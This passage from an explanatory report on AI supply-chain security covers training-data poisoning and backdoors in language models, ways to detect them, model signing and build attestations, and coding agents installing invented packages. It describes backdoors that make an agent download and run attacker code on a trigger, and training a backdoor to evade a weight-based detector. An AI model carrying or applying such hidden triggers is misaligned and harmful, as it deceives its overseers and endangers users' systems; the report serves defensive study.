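An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, and the number would grow with the dataset. If 250 documents are enough, a larger dataset gives no protection and even helps the attacker, because the developer has to collect text from more places.

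A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does not contradict what the model has learned about the trigger. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. By contrast, poison that makes a model worse at everything competes directly with the clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that this general damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share ε, C × ε^a.

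The 250-document result has limits. Producing gibberish takes no skill, the largest model was small by current standards, and the team did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that later turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach an advanced model to steal data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting text into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer.

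### What the 2026 experiments add

No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with larger models, but researchers have examined the two questions it left open: whether an attacker can get the text into the training data, and whether a harmful backdoor lasts.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comments on web pages, where strangers can add text to a site they don't own. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large public crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that Ai2 uses for Olmo 3. An attempt on a random page therefore succeeds with a probability of about

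0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this realistic with automated posting. But they did not post anything on real sites, where spam protection would stop some attempts. Their comments averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 2025 study, so 250 comments might well be too little text.

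Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a harmful backdoor lasts. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at that company.

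| Weights in the model | Success with the file path | Success with the rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are less alarming than they look because they count a prompt as a success if the agent obeys in at least one of 32 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³², which reaches 92.7% when p is about 8%. An 8% success rate is still enough for an attacker whose trigger appears every day on many computers.

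This experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short ones, totalling about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more poisoned text than in the 250-document study. The rare string then worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a comparable run with all 500,000 documents. A harmful action that has to survive clean training therefore seems to need much more poison than gibberish output does. However, this result comes from a single run, and the team did not test the more effective file-path trigger with the smaller number of documents. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data.

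The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Larger models kept more of the poison through later training in Hu's study, but less in Graf's. Graf's poison had no trigger and made models favour one brand over another. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, it raised the preference for that brand by 19 percentage points at first, but by only 2.6 after clean training. In the smallest, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Clean training may wear down a general bias because it constantly exercises the model's ordinary answers, but it has little effect on a backdoor because it never includes the trigger. If this explanation is right, a hidden behaviour lasts longer than one that shows in ordinary answers.

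### Parts that do harm only together

An attack can also work without altering the weights or the training data. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) describes an attack split between a wrapper script, which prepares the prompt and tidies the answer, and a configuration file, which holds the settings. Engineers often download both files with a model. The attack changes the model's answers only when the two files are used together.

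The wrapper contains an inconspicuous piece of text, and the configuration file contains two codes. Each time the program runs, the wrapper calculates one code from that text and a secret key, and another from its own source code. If both match the codes in the configuration file, the wrapper alters the model's answer. In the shop's case, it could add a sentence telling customers to send their returns to a different address. If either code doesn't match, the wrapper passes the answer on unchanged.

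A scanner that reads only the configuration file finds two meaningless codes, and one that reads only the wrapper finds no obvious trigger. If a reviewer changes the wrapper's logic to study it, the second code no longer matches and the behaviour disappears. Arif and colleagues tested the method on 15 open and closed models. It works with closed models because the wrapper acts after the model has answered.

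The attack is less practical than it first seems because the secret key has to be on the machine where the wrapper runs, and the attacker in this scenario can only publish files. Someone who can also change the victim's private settings has simpler ways to do harm. A careful reader of the wrapper would also notice that it calculates codes and sometimes rewrites answers, even without knowing when. Still, the attack is a good reason to test the finished application as well as each part, using the same settings it will have when customers use it.

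### Looking for a backdoor

Developers can try to remove poison before training. The 2025 study suggests how good a filter must be, since 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. If an attacker gets N documents as far as the filter, it has to catch a share of at least

1 − 100/N

to leave no more than 100. That is 60% for 250 documents but 99% for 10,000. False alarms matter less here than in most security work, because a developer can discard a suspicious document without reading it. Throwing away one in a thousand of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would cost 3.2 million and probably make no noticeable difference.

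Poisoned text is hard to recognise. Today's filters mostly screen for quality, and pages with poisoned comments passed Graf's filters almost as often as pages with natural ones. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf's tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. The most effective documents in Hu's experiment stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a technical fact. A filter for odd strings or fake conversations would miss them.

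After training, a tester can search for the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, which relies on models memorising some of their training text. The scanner lets the model write freely, collects phrases that may come from poisoned examples, and checks whether any of them makes the model behave suspiciously. This works less well when the trigger has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step, letting the model write freely, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional world. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

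Testers can also feed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt and watch for strange behaviour, which requires no access to the weights. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), this exposed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds on backdoored models and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of rounds on clean ones. At that rate, a clean model has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm over 200 rounds. The method found nothing in one of the six backdoored models.

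With the weights, a tester can look for the trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model with its parent and calculates how strongly the changes act on each token. Harmless fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens, so he makes the same calculation for several clean fine-tuned models and computes

z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

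A high z means the change is unusual for that token. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, but the models were tiny, with less than half a billion weights. An attacker who knows the method can also train the model to keep the trigger's score low. In a test of this attack, the method found nothing, and the backdoor still worked every time. A related method for spotting poisoned adapters worked less well on larger models. Its score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

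Khilar reviews proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. These proofs don't cover attackers who can only add training examples, so a derivative model from a skilled stranger may be harder to check than one poisoned through training data from the web.

Researchers can also watch a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But the researchers already knew the trigger, which made the models switch from English to French or German. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a check that works without knowing the trigger and runs while the model is in use. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large one accepts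 or rejects. When a backdoor fires, the large model tends to reject more of the draft.

| Method | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for memorised triggers, as Khilar reports it | 36 of 41 models | None | Triggers without fixed wording |
| Khilar's comparison of weights | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models | Attackers who train against it |
| Answers used as prompts | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds | Found nothing in one model of six |
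| *SpecGuard* | All but 0.3% of triggered requests, at worst | Mostly on short answers | A small model with the same backdoor |

The first row, which appears to describe Microsoft's scanner, is the best published result for whole models, with 88% detected and no false alarms. But a result of no false alarms means little unless many clean models were tested. If a scanner flags none of n clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 39% for six models. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean models, and even 1% would mean thousands of false alarms across Hugging Face. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models, and the scanner labelled clean ones "suspicious".

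A backdoor can be hard to remove even after it is found. When Khilar restored all the weights he had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors in the 2025 study, but in Hu's largest model the file-path trigger scored 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Removing the poisoned examples and training again is more dependable, but it requires the training data. Goodfire used this approach on an unintended fault in OLMo 2.

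The shop can protect itself more easily by having its refund software send every unusual refund to a member of staff. A customer who mentions a blue heron then gains nothing, whatever is in the weights. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, because the agent must eventually act, whatever the trigger was.

### How far openness helps

With a closed model, outsiders can only send prompts and study the answers. With published weights, they can use the other tests too, but some of these work better on derivatives than on original models. Khilar's method, for example, needs a trusted parent model for comparison. If someone publishes a fine-tuned version of a popular open model, its parent is available to everyone, but a model poisoned during its original training has no clean parent.

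Published training data fills part of this gap. If a scan of the weights suggests the word "ledger", engineers can look up every document that contains it, read the unusual ones, and find out who published them. Without such a lead, a person reading one random document a minute would need about 17 years for a 50% chance of finding one of 250 poisoned documents among OLMo 2's 3.2 billion. A description of the data alone would not reveal them either.

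Openness also gives attackers information. Developers such as Ai2 publish their sources and filters, so an attacker can test a text against the filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much this helps attackers. An attacker can still poison a secret dataset, but with less certainty about what will get through.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because attackers must choose their text before defenders inspect the data. This is true of datasets that contain the text itself, as Ai2's do. If a dataset is instead a list of links, an attacker can change the linked pages after defenders have inspected them. The publisher can prevent this by recording a fingerprint of every item, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. Developers will also lose some harmless pages, because websites change often.

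## What do signatures, build records and parts lists prove?

The hashes that protect a dataset also work for packages and models. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. A hash alone doesn't show who made the file or how, so publishers combine it with other records.

| Record | Question it answers | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Is this exactly the same file? | These weights match the copy that the engineers tested |
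| Signature | Who vouched for it? | NVIDIA published these weights |
| Attestation | What does the signer claim about it? | This pipeline built the package from this source code |
| Bill of materials | What is in it? | The assistant contains LiteLLM 1.82.6 |

A file can pass all four checks and still be malicious, because none of them tests what the file does.

### Signing a model of three files

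OpenSSF released a tool for signing models in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's signature format. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer file, which determines how the model splits text into tokens. The format covers all of them with one signature.

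A toy model with three files, each containing a single digit, shows how it works. The publisher's program first calculates each file's hash with a standard method such as SHA-256, which always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The table shows the first eight characters of each hash.

| File | Contents | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| Tokenizer | 2 | d4735e3a |
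| Weights | 3 | 4e074085 |

The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, then signs it with a private key that only the publisher has. Anyone may have the matching public key, which is used to check the signature. RSA, one of the older signing methods, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the manifest's hash is 4. The publisher calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33, and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the shop calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. Anyone could work out the private key from a public key this small, but no existing computer can do so with the numbers of more than 600 digits that real RSA keys use.

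To verify the model, the shop's engineers check the signature on the manifest, recalculate the hashes of the three files, and compare them with the list. If an attacker changes one byte, so that the weights file contains 4 instead of 3, the file's hash becomes very different, now beginning 4b227777, and the check fails.

The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with a different key. That signature would be valid, which is why OpenSSF's tool has users of its recommended method specify whose signature they expect. If the attacker deletes the signature, the shop is safe only if its software rejects unsigned models.

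Signing all the files together also prevents an attacker from mixing files from different versions. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine today's weights with last year's configuration file, and every signature would be valid. But an attacker can still supply the whole of last year's model, including any flaws the publisher has since fixed, and its original signature will be valid. The shop has to check separately that it has the version it wanted.

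### Signing with an account

A signature identifies the signer only if the reader knows who owns the key. An author's name without a signature is even weaker evidence, because anyone can type any name in that field. In May 2026, an attacker targeting TanStack's JavaScript libraries listed the author of a malicious change as "claude", with an invented GitHub address, according to the project's *Postmortem*.

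A familiar model name doesn't prove who published the model either. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's work on AI, says in an interview with the organization that several accounts on Hugging Face offer models called Llama. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, and others belong to security researchers who want to demonstrate this problem.

Maruseac recommends signing through Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account, so the publisher does not have to protect a private key for years. The publisher's program creates a new key pair for each signature. The publisher logs in, for example with a Google or GitHub account, and the login provider issues a token confirming the publisher's identity. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that account. The program then signs the manifest, records the signature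 in a public log and deletes the private key. A build pipeline can sign in the same way, using the name of its repository and release script as its identity.

The log records the time of each signature, so users can confirm years later that the publisher signed within the ten minutes. It also lets account owners look for signatures they did not make. Sigstore can't quietly alter an old entry. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash covers the whole log. Changing any entry would change that final hash, and outsiders keep copies of it. Proving that one entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, so 30 are enough for a billion entries.

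However, Sigstore confirms that a signer controls an account, and that control can pass to someone else. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* includes the case of polyfill.io, a service that supplied code to websites. The attacker bought the project's domain name and GitHub organisation. Anyone who trusted signatures from that organisation would have trusted the buyer's signatures too.

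### Records of how a package was built

Even a genuine signature from the right maintainer doesn't show that a package came from the public source code. A maintainer approved the XZ Utils release, but its archive contained a script that was missing from the repository. A build record, an attestation of where and how a package was made, can expose such a difference.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far users can rely on these records. The levels below come from SLSA's *Build* page.

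| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build service | Tampering during the build |

Level 2 already blocks several of the attacks on packages described earlier. The stranger who registered torchtriton on PyPI could not have produced a signed record naming PyTorch's repository. The attackers who uploaded LiteLLM directly in March 2026 would have had no record from LiteLLM's pipeline. *A Retrospective Survey* also lists an attack on popular npm packages, including debug and chalk, in which a maintainer who used two-factor authentication fell for an email headed "Update 2FA Now". Requiring a build record should have stopped that upload too. But in each case someone has to require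 the record, because an attacker can leave it out if the installer accepts packages without one.

Level 3 adds isolation. A build must not be able to alter stored files that another build uses, access the key used to sign the records, or leave anything behind that affects the next build.

### Valid records on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, during the Mini Shai-Hulud wave, somebody published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in about six minutes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) counts 42 packages with two versions each. The security company StepSecurity said the malicious versions carried valid Build Level 3 attestations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

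TanStack confirms that the releases went out under the identity of its real release pipeline, though its report doesn't mention a SLSA level. The trouble began with an automatic check of how much each proposed change would add to the software's size. GitHub ran this check on strangers' proposals with access to the project's cache, a store of downloaded files that makes later builds faster. One stranger's proposal put altered files in the cache, and two minutes later the stranger closed the proposal, with every visible change removed.

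Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted a harmless fix from another contributor. This started the release pipeline, which loaded the altered files. Malware in those files searched the machine's memory, found the token that proves the pipeline's identity to npm, and used it to publish the malicious packages. The pipeline's own publishing step never ran because the malware had made the tests fail.

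SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the framework, explains that the resulting records correctly listed the repository, the release script and the build service. They did not differ from the records on genuine packages. StepSecurity rightly concluded that such a record confirms "which pipeline produced the artifact, not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended". Checking how the source code was reviewed would not have revealed the malicious change either, because it was never part of the accepted source.

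The SLSA project accepts that the signatures were valid but disputes the level claimed for the build records. npm's records reach only Level 2, because its build services don't have to isolate one build from another. The project has an interest in defending its highest level, but its argument is convincing. The attacker altered a cache that another build used, reached the signing identity from inside a build, and left files behind for a later build, all of which the Level 3 rules forbid.

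Attackers would still have other routes under Level 3. Its rules do not cover the unsafe setting on the size check, which attackers can also use to steal publishing passwords. *A Retrospective Survey* names the same setting as the root cause of the August 2025 attack on Nx. Isolation would not have helped LiteLLM in October 2026 either, because the attacker had enough rights to rewrite the pipeline. A Level 3 service would have run the rewritten instructions and signed the result.

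To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project also has to use a shared build script instead of writing its own. It then relies less on each of its developers but more on whoever controls that script.

Both TanStack runs failed, but packages were published during them, the first batch eight seconds before its run ended and the second six seconds before. SLSA recommends an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. This simple check could have flagged the attack, but standard tools for checking records don't provide it. TanStack admits it was lucky that the malware broke the tests, because more careful malware would have left the runs looking successful. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first packages appeared.

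The problem has since recurred. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten more malicious npm versions in August, all with valid build records. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another such package in September. Projects can lower the risk by giving release scripts few permissions and pinning the version of every tool they use. Without such precautions, the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build", according to Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*.

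A stronger check for ordinary software is for an independent group to rebuild the package from the same source on its own machines and compare the two files. Those machines would not have had TanStack's altered cache, so a clean rebuild would not have matched the published package. This works only if a project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file. Rebuilding thousands of packages is also too much work for the shop. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could examine all the records for a package and publish one signed summary.

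### Why the same check fails for trained models

People can't normally verify a trained model by rebuilding it, because the weights differ from one run to the next. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they add many numbers at once in an order that can vary between runs. The tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

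Training is a little more reproducible than Cesarano and Monperrus suggest when they call it "inherently non-reproducible". PyTorch has a setting that forces many calculations to give the same result every time, though it usually makes them slower. But the setting does not guarantee identical results on different hardware or with another version of PyTorch, and an outsider checking a large model is unlikely to have the same machines as the developer.

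A signature can show that a user has the file its publisher signed, but not that the stated data and training method produced the file. Cesarano and Monperrus call this the verifiability gap. They imagine an attacker who takes over a developer's training machines and produces a model with a backdoor. The model has a correct hash, a valid signature and a complete set of attestations. If somebody suspicious repeats the training on clean machines, the weights will differ, but they would have differed without the attack too, so the difference doesn't prove tampering. The user has to trust whoever signed the training record, and the machines it describes.

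Signing a model more often leaves fewer chances to tamper with it undetected. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, want developers to sign during training and users to verify a model when they upload it, deploy it or train another model from it. Maruseac told OpenSSF about interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a saved checkpoint, from which the training then restarted. A signature on each checkpoint would catch a change made between saving and restarting, but not poisoned data or altered training code, because that damage is already in the weights when the checkpoint is signed.

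Cesarano and Monperrus think the most practical answer is to verify every step except training. Filtering a dataset, changing a model's file format and rounding its weights can give identical results each time. If a developer publishes a model and a rounded version of it, an outsider can repeat the rounding and compare hashes, and a mismatch is suspicious. This leaves only the training step uncertain, but most of the ways to plant a backdoor are in that step.

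Two methods could help check how a model was trained, but neither yet works at the scale of the largest models. One is to measure how much honest training runs differ and test whether a published model falls within that range. A model with a good backdoor might well pass, since the backdoor barely changes its ordinary behaviour. The other is to train on special hardware that signs a statement about which program it ran. This would make it harder to lie about the training code, but the statement would still be accurate if the correct code ran on poisoned data.

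### Tracing a model's ancestors

Cesarano and Monperrus define the traceability gap as the lack of a reliable way to list all of a model's sources and everything derived from it. The Stanford researchers had recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, but because of this gap, nobody could find those models automatically.

A family tree of models is hard to complete. A merged model inherits from each model that went into it. If every model has two parents, then going back five generations gives 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 ancestors. Suppose that each ancestor has a reliable record with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all 62 have one is

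0.9⁶² ≈ 0.15%

Real family trees are usually smaller and often share ancestors, but a single missing record is enough to hide where a backdoor came from.

A full history would also include decisions. If a developer lowers the safety score that a model needs before release, a different checkpoint may reach the public, even though the data and the training code stay the same. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and a related framework, in-toto, cannot represent such histories because they assume one parent and a predictable process. The claim about one parent seems overstated, since a SLSA record can list several inputs. Getting competing companies to supply the records is still difficult. They may have licensed data in confidence, want to protect their methods, or fear lawsuits over what they disclose. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore want attestations that reveal as little as possible,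 and expect that regulators or customers will have to demand them.

### A gate that checks the records

Records are useful only if somebody acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every outside model, dataset or package must pass before a company trains with it or puts it into use. The publisher supplies two sets of signed claims, both tied to the file's hash. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Release claims cover the file format, any code that comes with the model, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions the model needs.

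The gate checks whatever claims it receives, runs its own scans, and then admits the file, blocks it or quarantines it until a person decides. It records its reasons each time. If the review classifier that the shop considered is available only as an unsigned pickle file, the gate would quarantine it, and the report would include instructions for the engineers to convert it to a safe format or get a signature from its publisher. If the company has a tool that monitors programs as they run, the gate can use that evidence too. An unexpected internet connection would change the quarantine to a block.

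This is a sensible way to organise the checks, but Tan and colleagues have only proposed it and have not published any results. They plan to test it by copying the torchtriton attack on a private registry, trying malicious models collected from Hugging Face, and submitting models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of an attack's steps that trigger at least one rule. By that measure alone, a gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so their plan to count false alarms on clean files is just as important.

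False alarms may decide whether anyone uses a gate that checks models for signed training claims. Hardly any public models come with such claims today, so a strict gate would send nearly all of them to a person for review. Tan and colleagues also concede that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors, so a poisoned model could pass without review if its publisher signed plausible claims.

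### What a parts list contains

When malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared, companies needed to know quickly whether they had installed one. A company can check this in minutes if it has a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An AI-BOM also lists models and datasets.

Two formats for parts lists are in general use. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. The model section has fields for type, training, settings, limitations and energy use, and the dataset section has fields for size, collection method and known biases. CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, gives each model a model card that describes its design, datasets, test results and intended uses. Tan and colleagues chose CycloneDX for their release claims. Both formats can also store hashes, which matter because a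 version number can be misleading, as LiteLLM's was in October 2026.

Official requirements are stricter about ordinary software than about AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM covering at least the product's "top-level dependencies". If a product used all 48 of the projects that Cesarano and Monperrus examined, listing only those 48 could meet this minimum and leave out more than 11,000 packages. LiteLLM is often installed as a dependency of other software, so such a list could easily omit it. In August 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a draft that would add a hash to the minimum information for each component.

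An AI-BOM can contain only what its author knows and chooses to include. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that found that information about models' origins on Hugging Face is often incomplete and rarely signed. A program that fills in an AI-BOM from a model's public page would leave the same gaps. A buyer can still use an empty training-data field to see what to ask, but a wrong entry presented as certain could be worse than no entry.

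Maruseac hopes to produce parts lists from signed records instead of scans and spreadsheets. An OpenSSF program called GUAC would collect and connect the records. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025), a talk for scientific programmers, gives the example of checking, before models go into use, which ones were trained on a poisoned dataset. GUAC could do this only for models whose developers had recorded their training data honestly.

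The records may also become hard to manage. The current signature format holds one statement per file, so a model that has gone through many steps could come with tens of attestation files. OpenSSF's developers want to put all the statements in one file. They considered giving each statement its own line, but then somebody could delete a line, such as one recording a failed safety test, without invalidating the signatures on the rest. They had not settled on a format when Maruseac gave the interview.

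### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest with model signing. Its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each signed model has a badge on its page. Customers can also verify the signature themselves by installing OpenSSF's tool, downloading the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and running one command.

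The badge proves less than customers may think. In NVIDIA's example, Llama 3.1, the signature shows that the copy in the catalogue is the one NVIDIA published, but customers have to rely on NVIDIA for whether it matches the original that Meta trained. NVIDIA's instructions also fetch the certificate from the same service that supplies the model. An intruder who controlled the service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, and the check would still succeed. Customers can avoid this by getting the certificate from another source, or by keeping the certificate from an earlier download and investigating if a later one differs.

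Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, has been working with OpenSSF to create signatures automatically at upload and verify them on its own servers. Hugging Face is far larger, and signed records seem to be rare there. NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face could change that, since NVIDIA already has a working signing system for its own catalogue. But when a hub signs a stranger's model, the signature shows only that the stranger uploaded it.

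Neither NVIDIA nor Maruseac says how many users verify signatures. The number is probably low, since Nguyen and colleagues found no common pattern of checking a model's hash before loading it. For now, engineers must remember to run the check themselves. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually verify a model before loading it, and would like Ollama, a program that downloads models and runs them on personal computers, to do the same.

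A few careful users can still protect many others. Suppose an attacker replaces a signed model on a hub, and one downloader in 1,000 verifies the signature. The chance that none of the first 5,000 downloaders checks it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so somebody will almost certainly see the check fail and can warn the rest. This doesn't help if the attacker sends the altered file to only one chosen victim, or if the publisher signed a harmful model.

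### Which record helps against which attack

The table assumes that users reject anything without a valid record from the publisher or pipeline they expect. "Detects" means the record can help reveal the attack or identify affected systems, often only after somebody has reported the attack. A model's training record can do at most what the third column shows for a package, because nobody can confirm the record by repeating the training.

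| Attack | Signature | Build record, Level 2 | Build record, Level 3 | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a file after its release | Stops | Stops | Stops | Detects, if it includes hashes |
| Publishing an impostor under a private package's name | Stops | Stops | Stops | Detects |
| Uploading with a stolen registry password | Stops, if the attacker cannot also sign | Stops | Stops | Detects |
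| Altering files that the release pipeline reuses, as at TanStack | Does nothing | Does nothing | Stops | Detects |
| Rewriting the pipeline with stolen rights, as at LiteLLM in October | Does nothing | Detects, if the record shows the change | Detects, if the record shows the change | Detects |
| Buying or inheriting a trusted project | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Detects |
| Poisoning a model's training data | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Detects, if it lists the data |

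## What changes when AI agents choose the components?

A coding agent may install a component without anyone first checking its signature or build record. Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, combine a language model with a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results.

Suppose one of the shop's engineers asks a coding agent to make the assistant read receipts that customers send as PDFs. The agent picks a package, installs it, writes code that uses it, and runs the code to test it. The agent has the engineer's permissions, so a malicious package it installs can reach the same keys and passwords as one the engineer installed. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) points out that engineers used to catch some misspelled names and unfamiliar addresses just before pressing Enter. Claude Code normally asks for approval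 before running a command, but engineers can let several other agents run commands without asking.

Agents rarely add new packages to shared projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) reports that 1.3% of 26,760 code changes proposed by agents added a dependency. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known flaw 2.46% of the time, more often than human developers did. Neither figure covers packages that an agent installs on an engineer's machine, tries and discards, although these can also do harm.

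### Packages that do not exist

A language model sometimes suggests a package with a plausible name that nobody has published. If an agent tries to install it, the installer reports an error and no harm is done. But an attacker can ask the same model similar questions, see which names it invents, and register one of them. The next person or agent to follow the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the name for this attack, slopsquatting, came from a conversation about registries in April 2025.

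The first large study was Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues' *We Have a Package for You!* (2024). The team generated 576,000 code samples by giving 16 models thousands of Python and JavaScript tasks, some taken from a popular question-and-answer site for programmers and others based on the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the installation commands in the code and by asking each model which packages were needed, then checked the names against full lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

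Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were invented. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open ones. The team also took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. In 39% of cases the name never came back, but in 43% it came back every time, and an attacker would want the names that recur.

The newest figures come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the closed ones, at 4.80%.

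Churilov concludes that these models match the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is loose because Spracklen's team asked the models to list packages, whereas Churilov took names only from installation commands and lines of code that load a package. The name in a loading line may not match the registry, since many Python packages have one name there and another in code. An earlier version of Churilov's paper gave rates of up to 6.10%, partly because it counted some correct lines as errors. None of the five models was among the strongest available by autumn 2026.

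Smaller models that people run themselves can invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion weights, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieving relevant information for the model before it answered cut this to 11.5%. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. When *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested local coding models, the rate was 0% to 10% on routine tasks but 40% to 73% on questions written to provoke invented names.

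### How often somebody registers the name

Churilov also checked what had happened to the invented names about six months later. Of 2,282 names, 25 had since appeared on a registry, at least one of them with malware. If 4% of a model's suggestions are invented, and the registered names come up as often as the others, the share of suggestions that lead to a newly registered package is

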